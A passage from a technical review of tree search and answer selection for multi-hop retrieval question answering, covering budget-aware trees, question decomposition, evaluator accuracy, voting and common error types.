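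The trees above search for as long as their settings allow. Li and colleagues designed the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), from March 2026, to make the most of a fixed number of searches and output tokens. One language model does all the work, without further training. It first writes a short outline of the facts it has to establish and estimates how many searches this will take. The program adds the outline to every later prompt, and then repeats four steps:

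1. It picks a node to extend, favoring nodes with high values.
2. It tells the model what kind of step to take. If the node's value is at least 0.8, the model must answer. If the last step raised the value without reaching 0.8, the model goes one step further along the same line. If the last step didn't raise the value, the model tries a different query or line of reasoning.
3. In a separate call, the same model judges the new step. Values run from 1 to 10 and start at 1, and the model gives a change between −4 and +4. The program divides the result by 10.
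4. It deducts the cost of the step from the budget.

Li and colleagues ask the evaluator for a change in value because models tend to be overconfident when they rate the whole state of a search. Their prompt instructs the evaluator to be strict and to lower the value by at least one point when a search finds nothing useful.

The rule for picking a node depends on how much budget remains. Let r be the share of searches left or the share of output tokens left, whichever is smaller. The program picks node n with probability

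P(n) = V(n)^(1/r) / Σ V(m)^(1/r)

where V is a node's value and the sum runs over every candidate node m. Suppose the Otto Brill node has a value of 0.4 and the Clara Denholt node 0.6. At the start r is 1, and the program picks Denholt 60% of the time. With half the budget left, the exponent is 2 and the figure is 69%. With a fifth left, the exponent is 5 and the figure is 88%. The search thus begins by spreading its effort and ends by concentrating on the best-rated line. If the evaluator had rated Brill higher, the same rule would have spent the last of the budget on Brill.

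After the search produces its first answer, the program also averages each node's value with those of its children, so a promising step with poor continuations drops in value. The search continues until the budget runs out, and the program returns the highest-valued answer. If it has no answer when the searches run out, or when only 20% of the tokens remain, it makes the model answer from the best unfinished line of reasoning.

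Li and colleagues prove that, given enough budget, BAVT will reach a node that it considers ready to answer. The proof assumes that at least one path raises the value by a minimum amount at every step. For a success probability of 1 − ε, it is enough to take

(1/p) × (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε))

steps, where K is the number of steps needed on that path and p is a lower limit on the chance of picking the right node. The guarantee has little practical force at the budgets they tested. With K at 2, only five candidate nodes and a success probability of 95%, the formula gives about 570 steps, while BAVT's largest budget allows 20 searches. The theorem also says nothing about whether the answer is correct.

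### BAVT against voting

Li and colleagues compared BAVT with a vote over independent chains. The baseline starts new chains until the budget runs out, then returns the most common answer. Both methods searched the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot with the same embedding retriever and received five passages per search. The budgets allowed 5, 10 or 20 searches. They also limited GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 output tokens, and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B to half as many.

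With GPT-OSS-20B and five searches, BAVT averaged an EM of 33.8 over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, compared with 19.4 for voting. Voting needed 20 searches to reach 33.4. With Qwen3, a larger budget hardly helped voting, which scored 28.9 with five searches and 29.3 with 20, while BAVT scored 38.6 with five. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 repeats the same failed attempt when sampled again, and that BAVT prevents this by instructing it to try something different. BAVT's scores with Qwen3 also flattened as the budget grew, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in combining so much evidence.

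They then built the method up from its parts, using GPT-OSS-20B and ten searches. The table gives EM.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over chains | 34.4 | 20.5 | 14.2 | 38.1 | 26.8 |
| Tree, nodes picked at random | 24.3 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 39.2 | 21.5 |
| Tree with an evaluator | 35.6 | 26.5 | 15.8 | 45.6 | 30.9 |
| Full BAVT | 40.2 | 41.3 | 18.6 | 55.2 | 38.8 |

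An unguided tree did worse than voting, which is strong evidence against branching without guidance. On a small budget, an unguided tree spreads its searches over too many lines of reasoning to finish any of them well. Adding the evaluator made the tree score higher than voting, but by less than two points on HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

The budget rule added another 7.9 points. Li and colleagues say that without it the model keeps deepening promising lines instead of exploring. That seems inconsistent with the formula, since an exponent above 1 can only move the search towards the nodes with the highest values. Their other explanation, that the rule helps the search finish good lines before the budget runs out, fits better. If it is right, much of the gain may come from following one line more closely, as a chain does. They did not test a fixed exponent or a version that always extends the best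 node, either of which would have shown whether the gain depends on tracking the budget or only on greedier selection.

### How fair the comparison is

The budget counts searches and output tokens but not input tokens. This favors BAVT, because its evaluator rereads the history of a line after every step and outputs a single number. In the Varn example, the tree generated a third more output tokens than the three chains and processed 6,900 more input tokens. If Li and colleagues had counted input tokens, BAVT would probably have taken fewer steps within the budget, although prefix caching could have offset some of this.

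BAVT also has a written plan and a forced final answer. Li and colleagues mention neither in their description of the baseline, where only completed chains are counted in the vote. As described, BAVT always returns an answer, while a baseline chain that runs out of tokens adds nothing to the vote.

This may explain much of the result for GPT-OSS-20B with five searches. A reasoning model can use up 2,000 tokens before it finishes a single chain, and GPT-OSS-20B's voting score rose by 14 points as the limits grew. Qwen3 writes less before answering, and its voting score barely changed, so unfinished chains were probably less of a problem. BAVT still led by 9.7 points with Qwen3, so that result is better evidence for the method. The plan and the forced answer can't fully explain the GPT-OSS-20B result either, because the unguided tree presumably had both and still scored 5.3 points below voting.

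Voting is also a weak baseline when the budget is only five searches. If each chain makes two searches, that is enough for two complete chains, and a vote can't settle a disagreement between two chains. Voting did well in the studies that compared sampling at equal token budgets, but those studies allowed many more attempts per question.

Li and colleagues didn't compare BAVT at five searches with the natural baseline, a single chain that has the same plan, the same forced answer and the whole budget. They also didn't include a chain trained to search. One such chain, Search-R1 with seven billion parameters, averaged 36.1 on the same four question sets and the same Wikipedia snapshot, between BAVT's 33.8 with GPT-OSS-20B and 38.6 with Qwen3, both with five searches. This comparison is rough because the models and the number of passages per search differ, but it provides no evidence that an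 untrained tree is far better than trained chains.

### BAVT under tighter limits

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) tested BAVT with limits of one to three searches and 100 to 500 output tokens. An answer that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. The other methods tested included Search-o1, BATS, which tells the model how much budget remains and lets it decide how to use it, and AFlow, which fixes a workflow in advance.

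The fifth method is their own. It keeps BAVT's search procedure but adds a fixed rule for choosing between an ordinary search, a search for a missing bridge fact and an answer. For each option, the rule calculates

score = max(0, progress + structure − budget penalty) / cost

and takes the option with the highest score. Progress comes from the evaluator, structure reflects signs such as an unidentified bridge entity, and the penalty on further searching grows as the budget shrinks. A final check can repair the form of an answer, for instance by completing a name, without another model call.

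The table gives the average EM over the four multi-hop datasets with Qwen3-32B, calculated from the scores for each dataset.

| Searches | Output tokens | Search-o1 | BATS | BAVT | BAVT with the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 200 | 3 | 5 | 26 | 35 |
| 2 | 300 | 15 | 43 | 33 | 42 |
| 3 | 500 | 28 | 47 | 41 | 49 |

Over all four budgets, BAVT averaged 28, ahead of BATS at 24, AFlow at 20 and Search-o1 at 11, but behind the extended version at 35. BAVT's lead over BATS comes entirely from the two smallest budgets. When the limit rose from 200 to 300 tokens, BATS jumped from 5 to 43. The number of searches didn't change, so most of its answers at 200 tokens must have failed because it wrote too much. Among the runs that stayed within 200 tokens, BATS used about 190 on average and BAVT about 136, so the comparison at that budget mainly measures how briefly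 each method writes.

BAVT also had little chance to branch in this study. Even with three searches allowed, its runs within the limits averaged fewer than two, and a two-hop question normally needs two. The results are therefore evidence about knowing when to stop, with very little bearing on exploring alternatives. They also don't test Li and colleagues' result against voting, because Fang and colleagues had no voting baseline. Their token limit again covers only output.

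The gains from the added rule suggest that BAVT was using its budget poorly. In an ablation with two searches and 300 tokens, the extended method averaged 44 and BAVT 33. Removing any one of four parts of the rule, such as the budget penalty or the division by cost, lowered the average to between 32 and 35, so the parts seem to work only together. However, the full method scored three points higher on MuSiQue and Bamboogle in this ablation than in the main results at the same budget, so small differences may be noise. The rule also cut the average time per question from 20.9 to 15.2 seconds. With the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, results were mixed, and BATS or plain BAVT led on several datasets at the higher budgets.

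### A decomposition tree at the price of a chain

*Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, August 2026) shows that a tree can use less compute than a chain, though its tree breaks a question into parts rather than searching over alternatives. The system first tries to answer the whole question from one retrieval. If the model can't do so from the passages, the system splits the question in two, with the part that must be answered first on the left, and checks that the two parts still add up to the original question. It answers the left part, uses the result to reword the right part, and splits either part again if necessary, up to four levels deep.

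On the Varn question, the system would first separate the teacher's birthplace from the railway's arrival, and then the teacher from the birthplace. If it retrieved the passage about Otto Brill when looking for the teacher, it would probably accept him. It doesn't keep Clara Denholt as an alternative, so part of the saving comes from not exploring alternatives, which is the purpose of a search tree.

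Kim and colleagues made a reduced version that can split only the original question and writes shorter explanations, to match IRCoT's number of model calls. Both used GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages per question over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. PropRAG, a graph method, explores a prebuilt network of facts before the model answers.

| | IRCoT | Hi-Q, matched | Hi-Q, full | PropRAG |
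|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 2.92 | 2.93 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Input tokens | 43,701 | 4,641 | 12,343 | 1,411 |
| Output tokens | 74 | 131 | 558 | 88 |
| Seconds | 6.4 | 4.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 |

The matched version scored an average of 10.4 EM points higher than IRCoT, with gains of 3.5 to 18.1 points across the three datasets, and cost 8.5 times less at list prices. The full version added another 3.3 points and cost a third as much as IRCoT, though it took about twice as long. These results come from pools of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 passages.

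The ranking here also depends on the measure. Under a budget that counts only output tokens, as in the BAVT experiments, IRCoT would use the fewest of any method in the table and the full version of Hi-Q the most. PropRAG makes only one model call but takes the longest, even excluding the time needed to build its network. IRCoT is expensive almost entirely because it reads about 15,000 tokens per call. Much of that is probably worked examples and earlier paragraphs repeated across calls. The list prices include no discount for cached input, so prefix caching would probably shrink Hi-Q's price advantage.

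Hi-Q saves money mainly by splitting questions only when it has to. It split 10.7% of the questions from HotpotQA, 45.2% from MuSiQue and 48.6% from 2WikiMultihopQA. When Kim and colleagues made it split every question in a sample of 300, EM fell from 60.7 to 57.3 despite the extra work. They also trained a small model to decide when to split the original question. In a test on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, using this model raised the number of calls from 7.6 to between 8.6 and 10.4 without improving accuracy.

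In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues had the system try alternative first splits of each question. On MuSiQue's full collection of 139,416 passages, it made one, two or three different first splits, worked through each separately and took a majority vote, with a judge to break ties. EM rose from 37.4 with one split to 38.3 with two and 39.0 with three, while token use rose to 1.8 and 2.6 times the original. The separate attempts can run in parallel, so response time need not grow as fast as token use. Kim and colleagues kept the single split as the better trade-off between accuracy and token use. They suggest that bad first splits seldom affect the final answer, because a part that the corpus can't answer usually comes back unanswered and the system then splits it again.

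## How a search chooses among its branches, and how it goes wrong

A tree search can find the right answer and still return a wrong one. On the Varn question, the tree ended with two candidate answers, 1871 and 1884, and the result depended on how the evaluator rated a violin teacher. More searching wouldn't have helped, because the program already had every passage it needed.

A tree search can find a much better answer than the one it chooses. In *RASPberry*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran Monte Carlo tree search on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Always picking the best of the tree's candidate answers would have given an F1 of 87.8. Picking at random gave 51.8, and their own selection method gave 68.9.

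### What an evaluator has to get right

Suppose 20 of a tree's 100 branches end in the right answer. An evaluator that accepts 90% of right branches and 10% of wrong ones accepts 18 right branches and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted branches are right. If it accepts 30% of the wrong ones instead, it accepts 24 of them, and only 43% of the accepted branches are right. The share drops this much, even though the evaluator still accepts 90% of right branches, because the tree has four times as many wrong branches as right ones.

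Checking every hop doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the second evaluator checks all three hops, and every wrong branch went wrong at the first. The later steps of a wrong branch follow correctly from that mistake, as they did for Otto Brill, so each passes 90% of the time, the same rate as steps in a right branch. The two extra checks therefore remove 19% of the remaining right branches and 19% of the remaining wrong ones, and the share of right branches stays at 43%.

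More branches can make the choice harder. Suppose each branch is right 20% of the time, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Right answers score 8 out of 10. Most wrong answers score less, but one wrong answer in 50 scores 9, perhaps because its passages match the question word for word. Each branch then has a 1.6% chance of producing a wrong answer that beats every right one. With N independent branches, the program returns the right answer with probability

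0.984^N − 0.784^N

which is the chance that no such answer appears, minus the chance that no right answer appears either.

| Branches | Tree contains the right answer | Program returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 63% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% |
| 20 | 99% | 72% |
| 50 | over 99% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99% | 20% |

Adding branches helps at first because the tree is more likely to contain the right answer. Beyond about a dozen, extra branches mostly give the evaluator more chances to choose a wrong answer that looks convincing, and with 100 branches the search does no better than a single attempt. A majority vote would avoid this problem because these convincing wrong answers are rare, but it would fail if many branches reached the same wrong answer.

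### A test of evaluator accuracy, without retrieval

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator must be on two tasks: turning questions into SQL database queries, and solving school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. CodeLlama-13B wrote the candidates. The simplest method they tested was best-of-N, which they call re-ranking, with five samples. They compared it with repeated correction of the best candidate and with Monte Carlo tree search.

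The first tests used an artificial evaluator that was given the right answer but reversed its score in a chosen share of cases. When the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them. With a perfect evaluator, it answered 76.2% of the questions correctly on Spider, one of the two SQL sets, against 71.0% for best-of-N. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it repeatedly completed unfinished programs to score them.

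Real evaluators were less accurate. Given one right program and one wrong one, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the right one about 76% of the time on SQL and 94% on mathematics. GPT-3.5 did so between 64% and 72% of the time. Running the programs and showing GPT-3.5 the results raised its accuracy on SQL to about 90%, but tree search still had no clear advantage over best-of-N. On the harder SQL set, tree search scored 22.7% and best-of-N 22.3%, but tree search took an average of 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for best-of-N.

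Chen and colleagues also examined 61 cases, from runs with their strongest evaluators, in which best-of-N was right and tree search was wrong. In 35 of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, tree search had stopped before it found a correct program.

The models are now old, and current ones would judge a short SQL query better. More importantly, neither task involved retrieval. Running a SQL query can show that it fails, but no such test can show that a line of reasoning has identified the wrong teacher. The 90% figure also depends on how many candidates there are and how often they are right, so it isn't a threshold for multi-hop questions.

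Later studies of mathematics found similar limits with trained evaluators. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Tree search guided by such a model did no better than best-of-N and used more computation. The scores became less reliable as solutions grew longer, and methods that relied on every intermediate score did worst. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search was more efficient than repeated sampling at first but fell behind as the number of samples grew, because the evaluator discarded partial solutions that would have led to correct answers.

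No retrieval study described so far shows such a decline. But the evaluator matters in retrieval too, since BAVT's tree beat a vote only when an evaluator guided it. Wei and colleagues, in their survey of tree search, recommend best-of-N or a small vote when the evaluator's scores correlate only weakly with correctness. When search suits the task, they find that spending roughly 20% to 30% of the computation on evaluation works well.

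### Comparing ways to choose

Two studies each applied several selection methods to the same set of candidates, so differences in the search can't explain the results. Li and colleagues used the candidates from RASPberry's tree. Gu used four runs per question from the full version of SupportChain. Three were complete chains, and the fourth was a single search followed by an answer. The table gives F1 scores.

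| How the program chooses | RASPberry's tree, HotpotQA | SupportChain's runs, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.8 | – |
| The model judges its own candidates | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| Majority vote | 66.3 | 59.6 |
| Consistency of the reasoning | 68.9 | – |
| Most reliable run, by a fitted statistical model | – | 62.7 |
| Support pooled over matching answers | – | 63.0 |
| Perfect choice | 87.8 | 69.6 |

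Having the model judge its own work gave poor results in both studies. The small Llama model's judgments closed only 9% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice, while the vote closed 40%. Gu's newer model had the sub-questions, answers and quotations behind every candidate and still did no better than a vote. A model that misreads a passage while answering will often misread it again while judging.

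A program can instead check each step against the retrieved text, as RAG-Star's reward does. In SupportChain, however, between 95% and 99% of the steps quoted a sentence that really occurred in the cited passage, so checking that quotations are genuine rules out very few mistakes. On the question about a leader's visit to Ukraine, for example, one run wrongly identified the visitor as Pope John Paul II, citing a genuine sentence about a meeting on a different date. The check would have to establish that the sentence supports the claim, which again requires a model's judgement.

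*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that runs its own searches. It takes a finished answer, looks for evidence on each condition in the question, and returns a confidence score for best-of-N selection or a weighted vote. Such a verifier could search for what Otto Brill taught and find the passage about the violin, which the chain had already retrieved while searching for a birthplace. The test used BrowseComp, a set of live web questions, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a fixed corpus. Each check also needs further retrieval calls.

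Trained evaluators such as AirRAG's reward model do better where suitable training questions exist, but they don't always transfer to other questions. When Gu fitted SupportChain's statistical model on MuSiQue and used it on 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 was 7.5 points lower than with a model fitted on 2WikiMultihopQA.

An evaluator that sometimes picks the wrong answer may still give doubtful answers lower scores. When Gu's program answered only the half of the MuSiQue questions with the highest support, F1 rose from 63.0 to 84.7. The support scores are therefore useful as a ranking, though they are too high to serve as probabilities.

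### Choosing by the consistency of the reasoning

RASPberry's selector tests whether an answer survives when the model reasons its way to it again. The tree itself resembles AirRAG's, with seven actions that include rewording the question, splitting it, retrieving again and reconsidering an analysis. It runs eight rollouts and rewards each finished line by how often repeated samples of its final answer agree. The selector then works as follows:

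1. It cuts each finished line at a random point after the last retrieval, keeping all the retrieved documents.
2. The same model completes the line again, several times.
3. The program keeps the line if the new ending gives the same answer as the old one.
4. Each answer gets the score R = Q + N_f / N_u, where Q is its reward from the search, N_u is the number of lines that reached it, and N_f is the number of those lines that survived the check. The highest score wins.

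Suppose four lines on the Varn question answer 1871, with a Q of 0.8, and two answer 1884, with a Q of 0.7. If two of the lines for 1871 and both lines for 1884 survive, 1871 scores 1.3 and 1884 scores 1.7. The program returns 1884, although a vote would return 1871.

This outcome is optimistic. The check keeps the retrieved documents, so every new ending for 1871 would start from the passages about Otto Brill and Tarnholm and would probably reach 1871 again. If all four lines survived, 1871 would win by 1.8 to 1.7. The method can catch careless reading or a lucky guess, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake in the evidence.

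With Llama, the check scored 2.6 points higher than a vote, but with Qwen2.5-7B it scored only half a point higher (60.5 against 60.0). Repeating the completion matters, since Llama scored 64.8 with a single new ending per line, below the vote. Using a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the endings added little, giving a score of 70.4.

The check can be used without a tree. When Li and colleagues applied it to chains from IRCoT, F1 was 52.9, compared with 43.2 for a vote. In the main results, the program chose IRCoT's answers by the probability the model assigned to its own text, so much of RASPberry's lead there, 68.9 to 37.2, may come from better selection. But IRCoT's best score with any selection method was 56.7, so the tree probably supplied better candidates as well.

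The figure of 87.8 for a perfect choice overstates how well the search did. Some HotpotQA questions ask for yes or no, or for one of two named things. If the candidates include both options, a perfect chooser is always right, even if the tree found no evidence. A real evaluator can't recover all 19 points between 68.9 and 87.8.

### Mistakes that a single chain makes too

Hu and colleagues examined wrong answers from MCTS-RAG by hand and named three causes: an early retrieval error that later steps reinforce, confusion between related facts, and too much retrieved text. They don't report how often each occurred. A single chain can make all three mistakes, and most of the available error counts come from single chains.

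Retrieving a wrong passage early affects every query written after it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. Frederick Douglass published it, but an agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for it, and use the rest of its search budget on Nell's marriage. In a tree search, the reward can make this worse. If the evaluator gives a high score to the first branch about Nell, backpropagation directs more rollouts to that branch.

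Hu and colleagues suggest pruning branches when retrieval looks unreliable, but they didn't test this. Wei and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no branching. Their program keeps a list of unanswered sub-questions, searches for one at a time, and lets the model answer only when none remains open. They compared the same agent with and without the list on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. The table shows the results with one of the two embedding retrievers. The figures in all but the first two rows are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

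| Wrong answers | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 577 | 572 |
| A supporting passage never retrieved | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error, or a sub-question closed too early | 46 | 120 |
| Agent gave up | 69 | 97 |
| Disputed by the two scoring methods | 79 | 81 |

The list removed 109 failures of one type and added nearly as many of other types. Some of this change is only relabelling, because closing a sub-question before finding the evidence counts as a reasoning error when the agent has the list and as a missing passage when it doesn't. With the other retriever, accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with about the same amount of retrieved text. Keeping track of open sub-questions can therefore help a chain considerably, though the benefit varies.

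A model can confuse related facts even when the program has retrieved all the evidence it needs. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about which US president was in office when the first man landed on the Moon. The program retrieved passages about Kennedy's 1962 speech and Nixon's phone call to Neil Armstrong during the landing, but it answered Kennedy, on the grounds that he had set the goal.

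Many wrong answers come after the model has already found all the evidence it needs. *DetouR* (2026) traces wrong answers from search agents to the point where they lost the evidence. In 55% of the errors on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57% on HotpotQA, the model had every supporting page. When it received only the supporting pages, its EM was only 48.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3 on HotpotQA, although EM also penalizes differences in wording. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which covers scientific questions, an average of 58.6% of wrong answers came after the model had retrieved every required hop. *PRISM* gives a similar figure, 53%, for MuSiQue.

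Whether an agent more often fails to find the right document or misreads it depends on the model. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) classifies 3,273 errors that agents made over a document collection. The agent had the wrong document in 35.7% of them and misread the right page in 28.8%. Weaker models more often failed at retrieval or refused to answer, while stronger ones more often misread. Retrieval failures made up 21.4% of all answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they made up 4.0% of all answers, and misreadings made up 8.6%.

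Searching again seldom fixes a problem that begins after retrieval. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) separates questions where the needed passage was missing from those where the agent had the passage but didn't state the needed fact. Re-ranking the results improved accuracy by 25.3% in the first group, while further retrieval made almost no difference in the second. A branch that rereads the passages may help with a misreading, but the program then has to choose between two readings.

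Too much retrieved text can lead a search to answer the wrong question. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the program had to name the capital of the country with the longest coastline. It correctly found Canada, but the passages it retrieved were full of coastline measurements. One line of reasoning went back to check the length and answered 202,080 km instead of Ottawa. Checking that the answer was a city would have caught the error.

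Cutting down the text doesn't always help. When Gu gave SupportChain's chain four passages per hop instead of eight, F1 changed by about half a point or less on each dataset. Giving the final reader only the notes from each hop, without the passages, lowered F1 by 4.9 points on MuSiQue and 8.4 on HotpotQA. Giving it only the passages raised F1 by 1.9 points on HotpotQA but lowered it by 4.6 on MuSiQue, where there are more hops to keep track of.

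An agent can also overlook a document in a long list of results. *Question's Gambit* (2026) examines 79 wrong answers from GPT-5.5. In only three cases did the search fail to return any relevant document. In 53, the search returned one but the agent never opened or cited it, and in 44 of those it hadn't looked at a preview. In the remaining 23, the agent used a relevant document and still answered wrongly. More branches would lengthen the list of results, so better previews and ranking seem a more promising remedy.

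**A search can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence.** This mistake doesn't lower the score, so it is easy to miss. If a line through Otto Brill reached 1884 by luck, an evaluator that learns from final answers would learn to trust lines through Brill. *SAFE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a considerable share of correct answers in the standard datasets come from reasoning the evidence doesn't fully support. The deletions by Tao and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest the problem is widespread.

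The usual remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model using a second model that rewards steps for being logical and supported by the evidence. The trained model scored 2.5 EM points higher than Search-R1 on average and 9.2 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA. Its training started from 5,000 questions, compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1. The trained model doesn't need the reward model to answer new questions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing lucky answers, since step-by-step feedback also makes training more efficient.

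**Stopping too soon.** An agent may answer after finding only one of the two facts it needs. *AgentHop* (2026), which uses questions about scientific papers, separates agents that stop after the first relevant paper from those that keep looking but fail to find the second. The latter have not stopped too soon and need better queries. Some models stop without answering. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, refusals made up 48.2% of outcomes for the small GPT-4.1 Nano.

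A list of open sub-questions makes an early stop less likely, but the results from Wei and colleagues show that the model can still close a sub-question too early. *HiPRAG* (2025) adds a bonus to the training reward for steps in which the model neither searches unnecessarily nor skips a search it needed. A tree search can also stop too soon if its program ends the search as soon as one branch produces a complete answer, as in the tree that Chen and colleagues tested. BAVT instead keeps searching until its budget runs out, so a second branch may still produce an answer that contradicts the first.

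### Mistakes that come from having several branches

The remaining mistakes can occur only when there is more than one line of reasoning. No one appears to have counted how often they occur in a tree search over a fixed document collection, so the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and from independent chains of reasoning.

**Near-duplicate branches.** A model asked for several next steps often writes the same one in different words. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025), a study of mathematics, gives the example of "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" in separate nodes. Extending both takes extra compute, and the second adds no information. In retrieval, "teacher of the botanist Ilse Varn" and "botanist Ilse Varn's teacher" would return the same two passages and lead to Otto Brill twice. The duplicates would also distort a vote among branches, because Brill would be counted twice.

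AirRAG and Bagan's tree remove duplicate text, but a better test is whether two branches retrieve the same passages. *TreePS-RAG* (2026) drops branches that are too similar while it builds trees for training. In a version without step-by-step credit, turning off this filter lowered the average score on four multi-hop datasets by 1.5 points. Asking for a substantially different query may work better than filtering afterwards. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, agents that recover from a failed search usually try something substantially different from their first query.

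When most branches rely on the same false claim, a vote can select a wrong answer. A single chain can make the same mistake, but a vote makes it look well supported. Average accuracy can hide this harm. On the 198 hard science problems in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one small model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for another. Yet it lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the individual problems, respectively, because large gains on a few problems outweighed small losses on many.

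The same mixture can make a vote more accurate at first and then less accurate as samples are added. A few samples capture most of the benefit on easy questions, where the right answer is the most common one, while each extra sample makes the vote less accurate on hard questions. This explanation comes from earlier work cited in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026).

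Weighting the votes by confidence seldom changes the result. In Althoubi's tests, weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases. A confidence signal can even reverse its meaning. When a model assigned a higher probability to its answer, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning mode off but more likely to be wrong with it on.

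Using different models is more promising, because they are less likely to share a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes the limits of this approach in terms of the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the chance s that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose three models are each wrong 40% of the time and s is 0.5. If their errors are independent, all three give the same popular wrong answer on 0.8% of questions (0.2³). If they are always wrong on the same questions, this happens on 5% of questions (0.4 × 0.5³). No method based on agreement can detect those cases. In retrieval, models that search the same corpus with the same retriever may also retrieve the same misleading passage, so their errors could be more closely correlated than in mathematics.

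**A bad score can make a tree search abandon a good branch.** A single chain may also leave a good line of reasoning, but in a tree a noisy evaluator can cause this even when the model would have continued. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* finds that scores vary most on difficult problems, where one unlucky score can leave the search stuck in a poor branch. On the Varn question, a low first score for Clara Denholt would leave the search stuck in the same way.

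*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proposes treating each score as uncertain and choosing the branch with the highest worst-case score. If Brill scores 0.8 but could be wrong by 0.3, and Denholt scores 0.7 but could be wrong by only 0.1, the worst cases are 0.5 and 0.6, so the search continues with Denholt. The method depends on knowing which scores are unreliable. If Brill's score were too high and its estimated error too small, the search would still go to Tarnholm.
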